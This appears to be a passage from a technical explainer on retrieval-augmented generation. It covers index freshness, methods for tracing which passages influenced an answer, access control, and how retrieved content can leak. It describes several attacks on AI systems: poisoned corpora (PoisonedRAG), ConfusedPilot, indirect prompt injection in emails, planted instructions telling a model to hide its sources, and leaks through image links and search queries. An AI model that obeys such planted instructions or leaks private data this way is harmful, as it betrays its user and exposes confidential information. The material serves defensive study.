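The fastest way to keep an index current is to update it on every change. The document store notifies the indexing software whenever somebody edits, moves or deletes a file or changes its permissions. This can cut the delay from days to seconds, but notifications get lost, and most outside websites don't send any, so the software still has to compare the full lists of source and indexed documents periodically.

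An expiry time on each copy limits the damage when an update fails, because once that time has passed the system must fetch the copy again or stop using it. Halving the expiry time doubles the requests to the source, so an expiry time of a few seconds causes nearly as many requests as keeping no copy.

An expiry date on the statement itself lets the system recognise that B's terms ended on 31 December even though the file still exists. The experiment by Ahmed and colleagues suggests that large models use such dates well. But somebody has to record them, and the parties may replace a contract before it expires or extend it afterwards.

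Version links record replacements directly, for example "A replaces B from 1 January". Software can then exclude B from searches about the present and keep it for questions about last year. Some systems create these links automatically. One is MemStrata, which Yadav (2026) presents in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* on behalf of the company behind it. MemStrata stores facts as a subject, a relation and a value. When a newer statement gives a different value for the same subject and relation, a fixed rule retires the old one. In Yadav's tests, ordinary RAG returned a replaced value 15% to 40% of the time when it had to answer, and MemStrata almost never did.

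Such a rule must let one statement replace another only if it has the authority to do so. Otherwise, D would retire the terms in A just because it is newer. Retired facts can also come back. If the software rereads B after Ben moves the file, last year's terms may look like the latest statement. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) tests a guard against this. Such a guard must still allow real reversals, such as the parties agreeing to go back to last year's terms.

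An incomplete record of which documents have been replaced can be worse than no record if a model relies on it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with internet standards, whose publisher keeps an official record of replacements. Four models checked answers that cited a replaced standard. Each model saw the title, date and abstract of both the old and the new document, without any sentence stating the replacement. When the researchers added a correct record, each model caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. The researchers then deleted half of the replacement links, so that the record wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors the models caught.

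| Model | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With the incomplete record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Most of the models had the evidence to find the error but overlooked it when the record listed the old standard as in force. When the entry was changed to "no replacement recorded", which was true, they still missed most of these errors. Warning the models that the record was incomplete helped three of them, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5, for example, wrongly rejected 8 of 48 standards that a newer one had amended but not replaced, compared with none before the warning. The test covers one collection and few cases, though deleting a different random set of links gave a similar result.

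With a correct record, the models did no better than a simple lookup, which needs no language model. A builder could therefore use software to exclude every document the record lists as replaced, then have a model compare the rest without seeing the record. Shah and colleagues did not test this combination, but by the figures above, it would have caught 47 of the 48 errors with Gemini and wrongly rejected 6 of the 48 amended standards.

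The last remedy is to check the source just before the model receives the retrieved passages. The application checks whether each file still exists in the document store, whether its hash matches the one recorded at indexing, and whether the user may still read it. This covers only a handful of documents per question, so it takes far less work than constantly re-indexing everything. It would have stopped Ben's access to C on Monday morning. But it makes every answer slower, and if the store doesn't respond, the application must either refuse to answer or use a copy that may be outdated.

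Checking the source also can't reveal an amendment that somebody signed an hour ago and the software hasn't indexed yet, and B would pass all three checks. Ana's assistant therefore also needs a version link or an end date for B. An agent that works for hours should repeat the checks just before it sends anything, because the documents it read at the start may have changed and Ana can't correct an email the supplier has already received.

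## Which passages influenced the answer?

Suppose the assistant told the supplier that payment is due within 30 days and cited the contract, A. Even though A specifies 30 days, Ana can't be sure that the figure came from A, because 30 days is a very common payment period and the model might have written it without any contract in its context.

### Retrieved, cited, supporting and influential

A passage can have any of four properties that people often treat as one:

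| Property | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The passage was in the context | Look up the stored context |
| Cited | The answer names the passage as a source | Read the answer |
| Supporting | The claim follows from the passage | Compare the claim with the passage |
| Influential | The answer would change without the passage | Run the model again without it |

A passage can support a claim without having influenced it. If the model would have written "30 days" even without passage A, then A supports that claim but did not influence it. The reverse can also happen. When Westlaw's tool presented a company's promise as a court's ruling, the text about the promise probably influenced the answer but did not support it.

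*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, the search for sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, the search for sources that caused it. If a model misreads a passage, the first search may find nothing, but the second should find that passage. A reader checking whether a claim is justified needs corroborative attribution, while someone investigating a planted document needs contributive attribution.

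### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest test of influence is called leave-one-out. The software removes one passage, keeps everything else, and measures how much less likely the model becomes to give the same answer:

*sᵢ = p(answer | all passages) − p(answer | all passages except i)*

The model assigns these probabilities, one to each possible next token. Comparing them reveals more than comparing the written answers would. For example, removing a passage might lower the probability of "30" from 0.9 to 0.6, but the model would still usually write "30". Testing ten passages this way takes ten extra runs of the model.

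The method fails when passages repeat each other. Suppose an invoice in the context also gives 30 days, and the model's probabilities are as follows:

| Passages in the context | Probability of "30 days" |
|---|---|
| Contract and invoice | 0.98 |
| Contract only | 0.97 |
| Invoice only | 0.97 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Removing the contract and the invoice together lowers the probability by 0.93, but leave-one-out gives each a score of only 0.01, which wrongly suggests that neither mattered.

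Attackers who plant several similar texts create the same problem for an investigator. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) used PoisonedRAG to plant five false texts per question among the 50 that a system retrieved. On Natural Questions, only 24% of leave-one-out's top five texts were planted.

The opposite approach is to give the model each passage alone. The contract and the invoice would then both score 0.97. This method reached 87% in the test by Wang and colleagues, but it misses passages that matter only in combination. If one passage says Alice is taller than Bob and another says Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone would lead the model to answer that Alice is taller than Charlie.

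### Removing random subsets

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, removes many different combinations of sources. A source here is usually a sentence. For each run, the software decides at random whether to keep or remove each of the *d* sources, recording *vᵢ* = 1 if it keeps source *i* and 0 if it removes it. It then measures *f(v)*, the probability that the model would give the original answer from what remains. After a number of runs, it fits a linear model:

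*log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d*

The left side, called the logit, maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto an unbounded scale, which suits a linear model better. Each weight *wᵢ* estimates how much source *i* contributes and serves as that source's score.

In the example of the contract and the invoice, removing the contract lowers the logit by 0.4 when the invoice is present and by 6.4 when it is absent. Random removal produces both situations equally often, so the contract's weight is about 3.4, and so is the invoice's. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing the contract only when the invoice is present.

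The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and so sets most of them to zero. This reflects the finding that a statement usually depends on only a few sources. For the same reason, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only logarithmically with the total number of sources. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

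Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. To compare it with other methods, they removed the sources that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the original statement fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and several other methods. One of these used the model's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on each earlier token. That method came close with Llama but did poorly with Phi. In a separate test with injected instructions, ContextCite ranked the injection as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

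Attributing an answer this way costs about 32 times as much as generating it. The runs can take place at the same time, one set of runs covers every statement in the answer, and an operator can wait until somebody questions an answer before paying for them. Three other limits are harder to avoid:

- **Many copies.** If five passages all say "30 days", the answer changes only when all five are missing, which happens in one random subset out of 32. More than a third of all tests with 32 runs would contain no such subset. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting a few runs aside to check whether the linear model predicts them correctly.
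- **Sentences that depend on each other.** Removing the sentence in A that allows payment within 60 days leaves "This exception ends on 31 December" referring to nothing, or to some other exception.
- **Statements built on earlier ones.** If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the model can work out the second sentence from the first. ContextCite may then find no source for the age, although it rests on the document that gave the birth year.

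The last problem is worse for agents. Reading D might lead Ana's assistant to search for contract amendments, and the results might determine its message. Removing D from the final context could leave the message unchanged, even though the assistant would never have run that search without D. To measure this influence, somebody would have to rerun the agent from the moment it first read D.

### Tracing a wrong answer to stored passages

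Wang and colleagues built TracLLM for long contexts, where testing passages in many combinations becomes very slow. To find the five most influential passages among 200, TracLLM first divides all 200 into eight groups. It scores each group, keeps the five highest-scoring groups and splits each of those in half. It then scores the new groups and repeats the process until each group contains a single passage.

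One of TracLLM's scores is based on the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. The software adds passages to an empty context one by one, records how much each raises the probability of the answer, and averages the increases over different orders. In the earlier example, the contract adds 0.92 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes after the invoice, so its value is 0.465. The invoice has the same value, and the two add up to the full 0.93. Ten passages can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so software samples a few of them. TracLLM averages only the largest fifth of each passage's increases, because a passage that works only in combination adds nothing in many orders. It also scores each passage by leave-one-out and by testing it alone, then keeps the highest of the three scores.

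The table shows what share of each method's top five passages had been planted. One test used false texts from PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. In the other, the researchers inserted an instruction five times into documents averaging about 11,000 words. Both tests used Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | False texts | Injected instructions | Seconds per answer, false texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24% | 17% | 33 |
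| The model names its sources | 74% | 22% | 1 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 82% | 68% | 152 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 83% | 72% | 180 |
| Each passage alone | 87% | 94% | 2 |
| TracLLM | 89% | 94% | 144 |

Testing each passage alone took two seconds, less time than TracLLM, and did almost as well when each planted text could produce the false answer by itself. When the researchers divided a false claim between two texts that worked only together, testing passages alone found 36% of the planted texts and TracLLM found 91%. An investigator could therefore start with the quick test, then use TracLLM if removing the passages found by the quick test does not change the answer.

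TracLLM returns a fixed number of passages, regardless of how many an attacker planted. With one planted text per question, it found 92% of the planted texts, but only 18% of the passages it returned were planted. An operator who deleted every passage it returned would lose about four legitimate passages for each planted one.

The passages TracLLM finds do affect the answer. With three planted texts per question on Natural Questions, removing the five passages TracLLM ranked highest reduced the attack's success rate from 50% to 7%, compared with 5% when there was no attack. When three false records were planted among 50 in a healthcare agent's memory, removing the top five records cut the success rates of five attacks from 74–93% to 0–7%.

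Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with exact Shapley values will find all the responsible texts when the model gives the answer only if all of them are present, or when any one of them is enough. They infer that an attacker would struggle to plant texts that are both effective and hard to trace. But real answers often fit neither case, and the proof requires TracLLM to return at least as many passages as there are responsible texts.

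Removing planted texts from one context may also let other planted texts in the corpus take their places in the next search. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, address this by searching repeatedly. Their system, RAG-Forensics, starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It retrieves the top passages and uses a language model to judge whether each one is meant to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It sets aside the flagged passages and searches again until it has found as many unflagged passages as the RAG system normally retrieves.

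The researchers tested the method on two versions of PoisonedRAG and an attack that plants instructions, using three datasets and 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the texts correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of clean texts and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones. When the attacker had full knowledge of the method and planted texts that contained the correct answer or claimed to lead to it, accuracy fell to 96.4% at worst.

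RAG-Forensics judges a passage by its content rather than its effect on the answer. If the assistant had quoted last year's terms, the method would probably flag B, which did lead to the error but is a genuine contract that the company should keep. It might also miss a passage that the model had misread, since such a passage does not support the wrong answer. However, the researchers also test influence by removing every flagged passage and asking the question again. If the wrong answer comes back, they conclude that an attack did not cause it.

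Within months, largely the same team reported that RAG-Forensics fails when an attacker disguises the connection between the planted text and the answer. They propose a replacement, RAGOrigin. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, describe how it first ranks the corpus by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into blocks, each as large as a normal set of search results. It generates an answer from each block in turn and stops once enough blocks have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. It then scores each text in those blocks on three measures:

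- how close its embedding is to the question's
- how closely its meaning matches the question
- how strongly it leads the model to the wrong answer

The software averages the three measures and sorts the texts into two groups, so nobody has to set a threshold or know how many texts the attacker planted. The researchers tested RAGOrigin against 15 attacks on seven datasets, the largest with 16.7 million texts, and report that it outperformed the existing methods they compared it with. But two of the three measures give higher scores to texts that are similar to the question, so a contract clause that directly answers Ana's question can also score high on them.

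RAGOrigin also assumes that users report wrong answers honestly. An attacker who reported a correct answer as wrong might get the genuine passages behind it flagged. A company should therefore have a person check flagged documents before deleting them.

### Are a model's citations evidence?

A citation is faithful if the model relied on the cited document to produce its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that earlier studies mostly checked only whether the document supports the statement. A model can answer from what it learned in training and then cite a document that happens to agree, which they call post-rationalisation. The highest rate of unfaithful citations in their experiment was 57%. A reader who checked those citations against the documents could have found nothing wrong.

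In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) built software that separately measures whether an answer is correct, whether its citations match the documents that human annotators marked as relevant, and how much each document influenced the answer. They ran it on 7,405 HotpotQA questions with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, which answered 53.5% correctly and scored 71.6% on average for its citations. Because these are different kinds of score, the gap between them doesn't show how often a correct answer came with poor citations.

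The researchers did not measure influence in that run, because it would have required running the model about eleven times per question. Their only evidence on influence is one example. The model was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it correctly answered yes and cited the two right documents. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. Seven of the eight uncited documents counted as influential, but only one of the two cited documents did.

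This example is weaker than it looks. The software did not provide probabilities, so the influence score mainly measured how many words of the answer changed when a document was removed. The average score was 0.97 out of 1, so even the cited document labelled as weak must have scored at least 0.65. Removing almost any document made this small model write something different. The threshold was also the median score for the question, so about half of the documents would normally count as influential whatever their actual effect.

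Asking a model which passages led to its answer can work surprisingly well. In tests by Wang and colleagues on Natural Questions, 88% of the passages named by GPT-4o, a larger model, were planted, about the same share as for TracLLM. But when the planted texts also included an instruction not to cite them, the share fell to 50%. On MS-MARCO, it fell from 77% to 37%. In the tests of RAG-Forensics, GPT-4o-mini had to explain which passages it was using as it answered. Its explanations left out 17% to 33% of PoisonedRAG's texts, but almost none of the planted instructions.

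A model's account of its sources can suggest which passages influenced the answer, but it is weak evidence. The model generates the account from the same context as the answer, so a text that can manipulate the answer can also manipulate the account. Removing the cited passage and running the model again is a better test because it shows how the answer changes without relying on the model's account.

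### When the model already knew the answer

Methods such as ContextCite measure how much a passage influenced the answer. If the model learned a fact in training, removing the passage that states it may not change the answer. The passage then correctly gets a low score, even if it fully supports the answer.

Wang and colleagues suggest also measuring how likely the model is to give the answer with no passages. If Ana's assistant would probably write "30 days" without any documents, its training could have produced the figure, though that doesn't prove it did. The contract and the training may each have been enough, like the contract and the invoice earlier, but nobody can remove a single fact from the model's training to test whether the contract alone would have produced the answer.

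Changing the passage can reveal more than removing it. An investigator could write 47 days into a test copy of A, remove any other documents that give 30, and run the model again. If the new message gives 47 days, the model is using the contract for this question. When Lewis and colleagues ran a similar test on a larger scale, swapping the 2016 and 2018 copies of Wikipedia, many of the system's answers changed. Such a test shows that the model follows the passage when the two disagree, but not that it needed the passage for its original answer.

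The influence of the internal memo, C, is easier to measure in one respect, because the model is unlikely to have learned the company's margins in training. But copies can still hide that influence. If a meeting summary repeats a figure from C, removing C alone may leave the message unchanged, so a low score for C would be a poor reason to let the supplier read the message.

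## Who may have a document retrieved for them?

Ana may read C, the internal memo on margins, but a new trainee at her company may not. If both ask the assistant how much room there is to negotiate with the supplier, it should retrieve C only for Ana.

Document stores usually give each file an access control list, which names the people or groups who may read, edit or share it. C's list contains Ana and Ben. Large organisations mostly list groups or roles, so that nobody has to update the lists on thousands of files when someone changes jobs.

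Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, express the rule for a search as a formula. For a question *q* from a user *u*, the system should return only

*{ d in D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }*

where *D* is the corpus, *θ* is the minimum relevance score and *P* is the access policy. Ordinary search software tests only the first condition. Some builders leave the second to the language model, by telling it not to disclose restricted material. Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *SD-RAG*, object that models remain vulnerable to prompt injection. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may leak anything it receives, so the application has to check permissions before it assembles the context.

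### Whose rights does the search use?

Indexing software needs an account that can read every file it indexes. The easiest way to build an assistant is to let it search with the same account. The trainee can't open C, but an assistant built this way can, and its answer passes on what C contains. This leak requires no attack, and the document store's log shows only that an authorised account opened the file.

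This is a simple case of the confused deputy problem, since the assistant uses its own wide authority for someone who has less. Arceo and Narsing describe the same fault in tools that run with the agent's credentials instead of the user's. The application can fix this by passing on the user's identity with every search and tool call, so that the trainee's request runs with the trainee's rights. A builder can narrow those rights further for each task. For instance, Ana may be allowed to read her team's salary files, but the assistant doesn't need them to send payment terms.

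These checks have to run on a server the company controls. If a program on the user's computer decides which searches and tools to run, the user can modify it to skip the checks.

An assistant that has only the user's rights can still become a confused deputy for someone else. The survey by Xu and colleagues lists ConfusedPilot, a 2024 attack in which a document planted in a company's corpus contains instructions for the assistant. An employee who can add files but can't read C might plant such a document and wait for Ana to ask a question that retrieves it. The assistant would follow the instructions with Ana's rights, which include access to C. An access check would not prevent this, because Ana may read both documents.

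### Filtering before the search or after it

If a system retrieves the ten best passages and then removes eight that the user may not read, the model receives only two, even though the index may contain many more permitted passages that ranked slightly lower. Filtering before the search avoids this loss. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) proposes storing the permitted roles with each document and searching only the documents the user may read.

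The loss can be much larger than in this example. If a user is allowed to read 1% of a corpus, and those passages match the question no better than the rest, ten results will contain 0.1 permitted passages on average. The system would have to retrieve about 1,000 passages to find ten permitted ones. Most people ask about their own work, so the real loss is usually smaller. Arceo and Narsing note that filtering after the search still keeps forbidden text from the model but misses more relevant passages as the corpus grows. They recommend index software that can apply the filter during the search.

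Filtering results after retrieval can also reveal that hidden documents exist. Someone who asks about a planned takeover and gets two results instead of the usual ten can guess that the other eight are hidden. Showing each result's original rank has the same effect, because the missing numbers belong to hidden passages.

Scores can reveal information about restricted documents even if the filter runs first. The BM25 keyword method gives rare words more weight. If the software counts words across the whole index, adding many restricted documents about a takeover lowers the weight of "takeover" in everyone's results. A user who sees the scores could notice the change. The software can prevent this by hiding the scores or counting words only in documents the user may read.

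*Integrating Access Control with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Tackman and colleagues, 2025) describes a small system, which Xu and colleagues call AC-RAG, that filters documents after the search. It looks up each retrieved document in a permissions database and passes only the permitted ones to the model. The researchers tested it on 40 patient profiles written by GPT-4, with one access level that covered all the profiles and another that covered only a few. In their examples, a restricted user who asked about two patients' symptoms received only the symptoms of the patient whose profile the user could read.

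The researchers say the system also handled random questions correctly, but they give no number and describe no attempts to get around the checks. They acknowledge that the small sample and simple access levels limit what the test can show. With only 40 profiles and questions that name a patient, filtering after retrieval was also unlikely to lose much.

One of the refusals may still reveal medical information. When the restricted user asked for Lisa Nguyen's treatment plan, the model received no text from her profile. It replied that it had no access to the plan and suggested asking a named user with higher access. That reply may suggest that Lisa Nguyen is a patient. A system can avoid this by giving the same reply for forbidden and nonexistent records, but then a nurse with a legitimate need won't learn whom to ask.

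### Several customers in one index

A company that sells an assistant to many customers could give each one its own index and its own copies of the models. With 50 customers and three models, it would run 150 copies instead of three. Sharing is much cheaper, but a missing filter can then expose one customer's documents to another, possibly a competitor.

In Arceo and Narsing's tests of a shared index without access checks, 98% to 100% of probes returned another customer's data, which shows that ranking by relevance provides almost no separation between customers. They report that access checks eliminated these leaks and added negligible delay. They were testing software from their own project. Because the probes were meant to find leaks, the results don't show how often an ordinary question would cause one.

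Arceo and Narsing state several assumptions that the protection depends on. The login system must identify the customer correctly, the ownership label that each document receives on entry must never change, and the index software must apply the filter faithfully. The protection does not protect against staff with access to the underlying machines. The checks also cover only the model's context, so they would not help if somebody trained the shared model on one customer's documents.

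### Permissions that were already too wide

Access checks enforce the permissions as they stand. Suppose somebody saved a copy of C four years ago in a project folder that the whole company can open, and nobody noticed because nobody had a reason to look there. An assistant that searches by meaning will find the copy for the first employee who asks about margins, and the access check will correctly allow this, because the employee has permission to read the file.

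A company should therefore review its permissions before connecting an assistant, starting with folders open to everyone. Someone can also log in as an ordinary employee and ask the assistant about salaries, dismissals and other sensitive subjects. Until the review is complete, the company can index only the folders it has checked, which makes the assistant less useful but avoids exposing forgotten files. If the company later corrects a permission, it must also update the index.

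### When a permitted document leads to a forbidden one

Some systems combine the search with a knowledge graph that links each passage to the people, companies and other things it mentions. After finding the best passages, the system follows these links to collect related material. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) shows how this can bypass a filter that works correctly.

In one of his examples, an engineer asks about her company's login service, and the search returns engineering documents she may read. The graph links the login service to CloudCorp, a supplier that another organisation in the same system also uses. The software follows the links through CloudCorp to the other organisation's confidential documents about security incidents and adds them to the context. It checks the engineer's access rights when it runs the search, but not when it follows the links.

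Thornton tested this with 1,000 artificial documents belonging to four organisations. For 350 ordinary questions, the filtered search alone never put forbidden material in the context. With the graph added, forbidden material entered the context for 334 of the questions, or 95%, although nobody had planted any documents. On average, it made up 16 of about 110 items. In about half of the 334 cases, the connection did not involve any of the names Thornton had deliberately shared between organisations. Dates, sums of money and general terms were enough to connect unrelated documents.

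The rate was lower in real documents. It was about 70% for 50,000 emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company, with its departments treated as separate organisations. It was about 9% for annual reports from 20 companies, because the reports shared fewer distinctive names.

Checking the user's rights at every hop (each step along a link) reduced the rate to zero in all three collections, without noticeable delay. This result is less surprising because the check and the measurement relied on the same labels, so a confidential document wrongly labelled as public would pass both. The test still shows that checking at every hop is enough if the labels are right. With the check, the context for ordinary questions shrank from 110 items to 56, although only 16 had been forbidden. The context therefore also lost about 38 permitted items, which may make some answers less complete.

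Material in the context doesn't always appear in the answer. Thornton measured how often leaked names appeared in answers and found rates from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the collection. A language model judged the answers, and in some tests it judged its own.

### Is this document in the corpus?

Some systems are designed to answer from documents that their users can't open. For example, a manufacturer's support assistant may draw on internal repair reports. The user is entitled to an answer but not to the reports, so a filter that removed the reports would prevent the assistant from using them to answer.

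Such answers can still reveal whether a particular document is in the corpus, and trying to find this out is called membership inference. A document's presence can itself be sensitive, for instance if the corpus contains an addiction clinic's records or contracts with a competitor. Xu and colleagues describe several methods, including comparing the system's output with the suspected document and asking questions whose answers depend on whether the document is present. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers can also use the confidence scores that some systems give with their answers.

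One correct answer is weak evidence that a document is in the corpus, because the model may have guessed it or learned it in training. Suppose an attacker asks ten questions about a suspected contract and the system answers eight correctly. If it correctly answers only one of ten similar questions about a contract known to be absent, the difference is strong evidence that the suspected contract is in the corpus.

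The same technique has a legitimate use. S-RAG, which Xu and colleagues count among the attacks, lets people test whether a system has taken in their personal data without permission. Defences such as Mirabel, which suppress the signals that reveal membership, might also make these tests harder.

### Copying the corpus with repeated questions

In an extraction attack, a user tries to recover as much of the stored text as possible. *LeakDojo* (2026) summarises the usual assumptions: the attacker can only ask a limited number of questions and read the answers, and doesn't know how the system works inside.

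*The Good and The Bad* (2024) shows that retrieval exposes the corpus to extraction but makes the model less likely to repeat its training data. The researchers gave models the first 100 tokens of training examples and compared the continuations with the original text. With retrieved documents in the context, the models reproduced much less of it. Retrieval also reduced the leakage of personal details from the training data, far more than adding random text or a protective instruction did. Keeping sensitive records in a corpus therefore has an advantage over training a model on them, provided that the builder controls access to the corpus. It is also easier to filter or delete a document in a corpus than to remove one from a trained model.

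*Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes a system repeat the text it has retrieved. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that this kind of attack succeeded against all 25 customised versions of ChatGPT tested, with at most two queries each. Success means obtaining some of the stored text, since two queries retrieve only a small part of a large corpus. In tests on nine open models, the larger ones scored above 70 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. Large, coherent passages leaked more, so builders face a trade-off, because such passages are also more likely to keep an exception together with its end date.

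Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that systems using knowledge graphs may leak less of the original text but are much more likely to reveal names and the relationships between them. The leakage rate for this structured information was lowest when the system retrieved five items per question, and often exceeded 70% when it retrieved ten or fifteen. Liu and colleagues warn that an attacker who chose questions with little overlap could eventually copy the entire graph.

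Blocking suspicious questions won't stop every attack. Xu and colleagues describe IKEA, which extracts knowledge through questions that look harmless, and RAGCRAWLER, which uses connections within the corpus to choose its next question. A defence therefore has to examine a user's questions as a series. SEAL-Tag and DP-SynRAG are the only defences in the survey that address this kind of open-ended extraction.

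If the system filters by the user's rights, extraction can yield only documents the user may already read. The danger is then mostly scale, as when a departing employee copies thousands of files through the assistant. But permitted documents can also reveal a restricted fact when combined. Someone who may read the company's purchase invoices and its price list can calculate the margins in C without opening it. An assistant makes this easier because it can find and combine the figures in seconds.

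### What differential privacy promises and costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one document can change what a system reveals. For every possible answer, it requires that

*Pr[answer | corpus with the document] ≤ e^ε · Pr[answer | corpus without it]*

and that the same holds with the two corpora exchanged. For example, with *ε* = 0.1, an answer that the assistant would give in 50% of runs without C must appear in 45% to 55% of runs with C, so seeing that answer once says very little about whether C is there. A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection. One way to meet the requirement is to answer separately from several groups of documents, add random noise to the votes and return the winning answer.

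The cost in answer quality follows from the definition, because a useful answer often depends on a single document. In the earlier example, the model wrote "30 days" with a probability of 5% when it had neither the contract nor the invoice, and 97% when it had only the contract. Differential privacy would cap the second figure as follows:

| *ε* | Highest permitted probability of "30 days" with the contract |
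|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 95% |

At *ε* = 3 the system could still answer well, but a rise from 5% to 95% would let an attacker infer that the contract is probably in the corpus. When the answer depends on one document, any method that meets the definition must trade accuracy against privacy. Accuracy suffers much less for a question such as the most common payment period across 500 contracts, because removing one contract hardly changes the result.

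Repeated questions weaken the protection. Ten answers at *ε* = 0.1 can together reveal as much as one answer at *ε* = 1, so the system must eventually add more noise or stop answering. DP-SynRAG avoids this by generating an artificial corpus once, within a fixed privacy limit. Users can then query the corpus as often as they like, but the limit prevents it from reliably preserving a detail found in only one original document.

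*SecureRAG* (2025), which proposes a rival method, also criticises differential privacy for reducing accuracy and for leaving systems vulnerable to attackers who reconstruct text from embeddings. When Ana asks about A, reducing accuracy would serve no purpose, because she may read the whole contract. Differential privacy suits systems whose users may learn general patterns from documents but not the contents of any single document.

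### Permission to read and permission to send

Every access check should let the assistant retrieve C for Ana, because she may read it, but none of them tests whether its contents may be sent to the supplier. Excluding C from the search would keep its contents out of the message but also prevent Ana from using the memo to decide what to offer.

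## By what routes does retrieved content reach the wrong recipient?

Ana can read the email to the supplier before it goes out, and she would probably notice a figure from C, the internal memo on margins. But her assistant also passes on content in ways she doesn't see. It sends queries to search companies, fills in calendar entries, saves notes, and gives the whole context to whoever runs the language model.

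### Willison's three conditions

An outsider can steal data through an AI assistant if the assistant has access to private data, is exposed to malicious text, and can send data out. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

Ana's assistant meets all three conditions. It can open C, it reads emails from strangers, and it can write to the supplier. The outsider's email, D, only makes a false claim about payment terms, but its sender could have attempted indirect prompt injection by adding an instruction to include the company's margins in the reply.

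Removing any one of the conditions prevents this kind of theft. An assistant that can't open C can't leak it, and one that never reads a stranger's email never receives the instruction. If it can't send anything, it can only show C to Ana, who is allowed to read it anyway. But Ana uses the assistant to read the supplier's emails and answer them using the company's documents, so each restriction makes it less useful to her.

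Willison expects the same security problem wherever all three conditions are present. An attempt can fail, since a model may ignore an instruction it finds in an email, but an attacker can try many times at almost no cost. If each email independently had a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent a hundred would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

The conditions don't have to hold at the same moment. The assistant might save the stranger's instruction as a note on Monday and open C on Thursday with the note in its context. The conditions also describe only theft through planted text. An accidental leak requires only private data and somewhere for it to go.

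### Destinations that are easy to overlook

Nobody building an assistant forgets that an email sends data out. Other destinations are less obvious:

| Destination | How content gets there | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Link | The model writes a web address that contains data, and the user clicks it | Whoever runs the website |
| Image | The program showing the answer loads a picture from such an address | Whoever runs the server |
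| Search query | The agent searches for names or figures from a document | The search company |
| Tool argument | The agent passes text to a translation or booking service | The company behind the tool |
| Calendar entry | The agent writes a summary into an event | Everyone who can see the event |
| Shared file | The agent saves a draft in a project folder | Everyone with access to the folder, now or later |
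| Memory | The assistant saves a note | Anyone whose later question retrieves it |
| Model host | The application sends the context with every call | The host, and any company it passes requests to |

The list of routes can't be complete. Praetorian, a security company that The Hacker News quoted in January 2026, points out that any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to may let content leak, however well the builders have secured the chat window.

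Images are especially risky because the user doesn't have to click anything. To show an image, a program requests it from a web address, and the server there receives the whole address, including any text added to it. Ordinary websites use such text to pass on a search term or a customer number. If the model writes an image address that contains a number from C, the program discloses that number to the server when it tries to display the image, even if the server has no image to send back.

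Retrieved content can also reach the wrong people inside the company. Only Ana and Ben may read C. If the assistant saves a summary of C in a project folder that they share with 18 colleagues, those colleagues can read the summary even though they may not read C. More people can gain access later, because whoever adds a new member to the project probably won't check what the assistant saved there.

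### What search queries give away

A research agent can reveal information from a private document without copying a sentence from it. Suppose Ana asks her agent whether the company can afford to pay the supplier sooner. The agent opens C, finds a margin of 11% on one product, and searches the web for typical margins for comparison. If the query names the product and the figure, the search company receives the product's margin from the memo.

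An agent that rewrites its query after each round of results can easily leak retrieved content through its searches. The rewritten query may include details from the documents the agent has just read. Those details make the search more precise, so a builder who wants good results has a reason to encourage the behaviour that causes the leak.

Queries that look harmless separately can reveal a secret together. Suppose Ana's company is planning to buy one of 200 smaller firms, and an agent is helping to prepare the plan:

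| The agent searches for | Firms that still fit |
|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 200 |
| Takeover rules in the packaging industry | 20 |
| Employment law in Portugal | 4 |
| Refinancing a loan that falls due in March | 1 |

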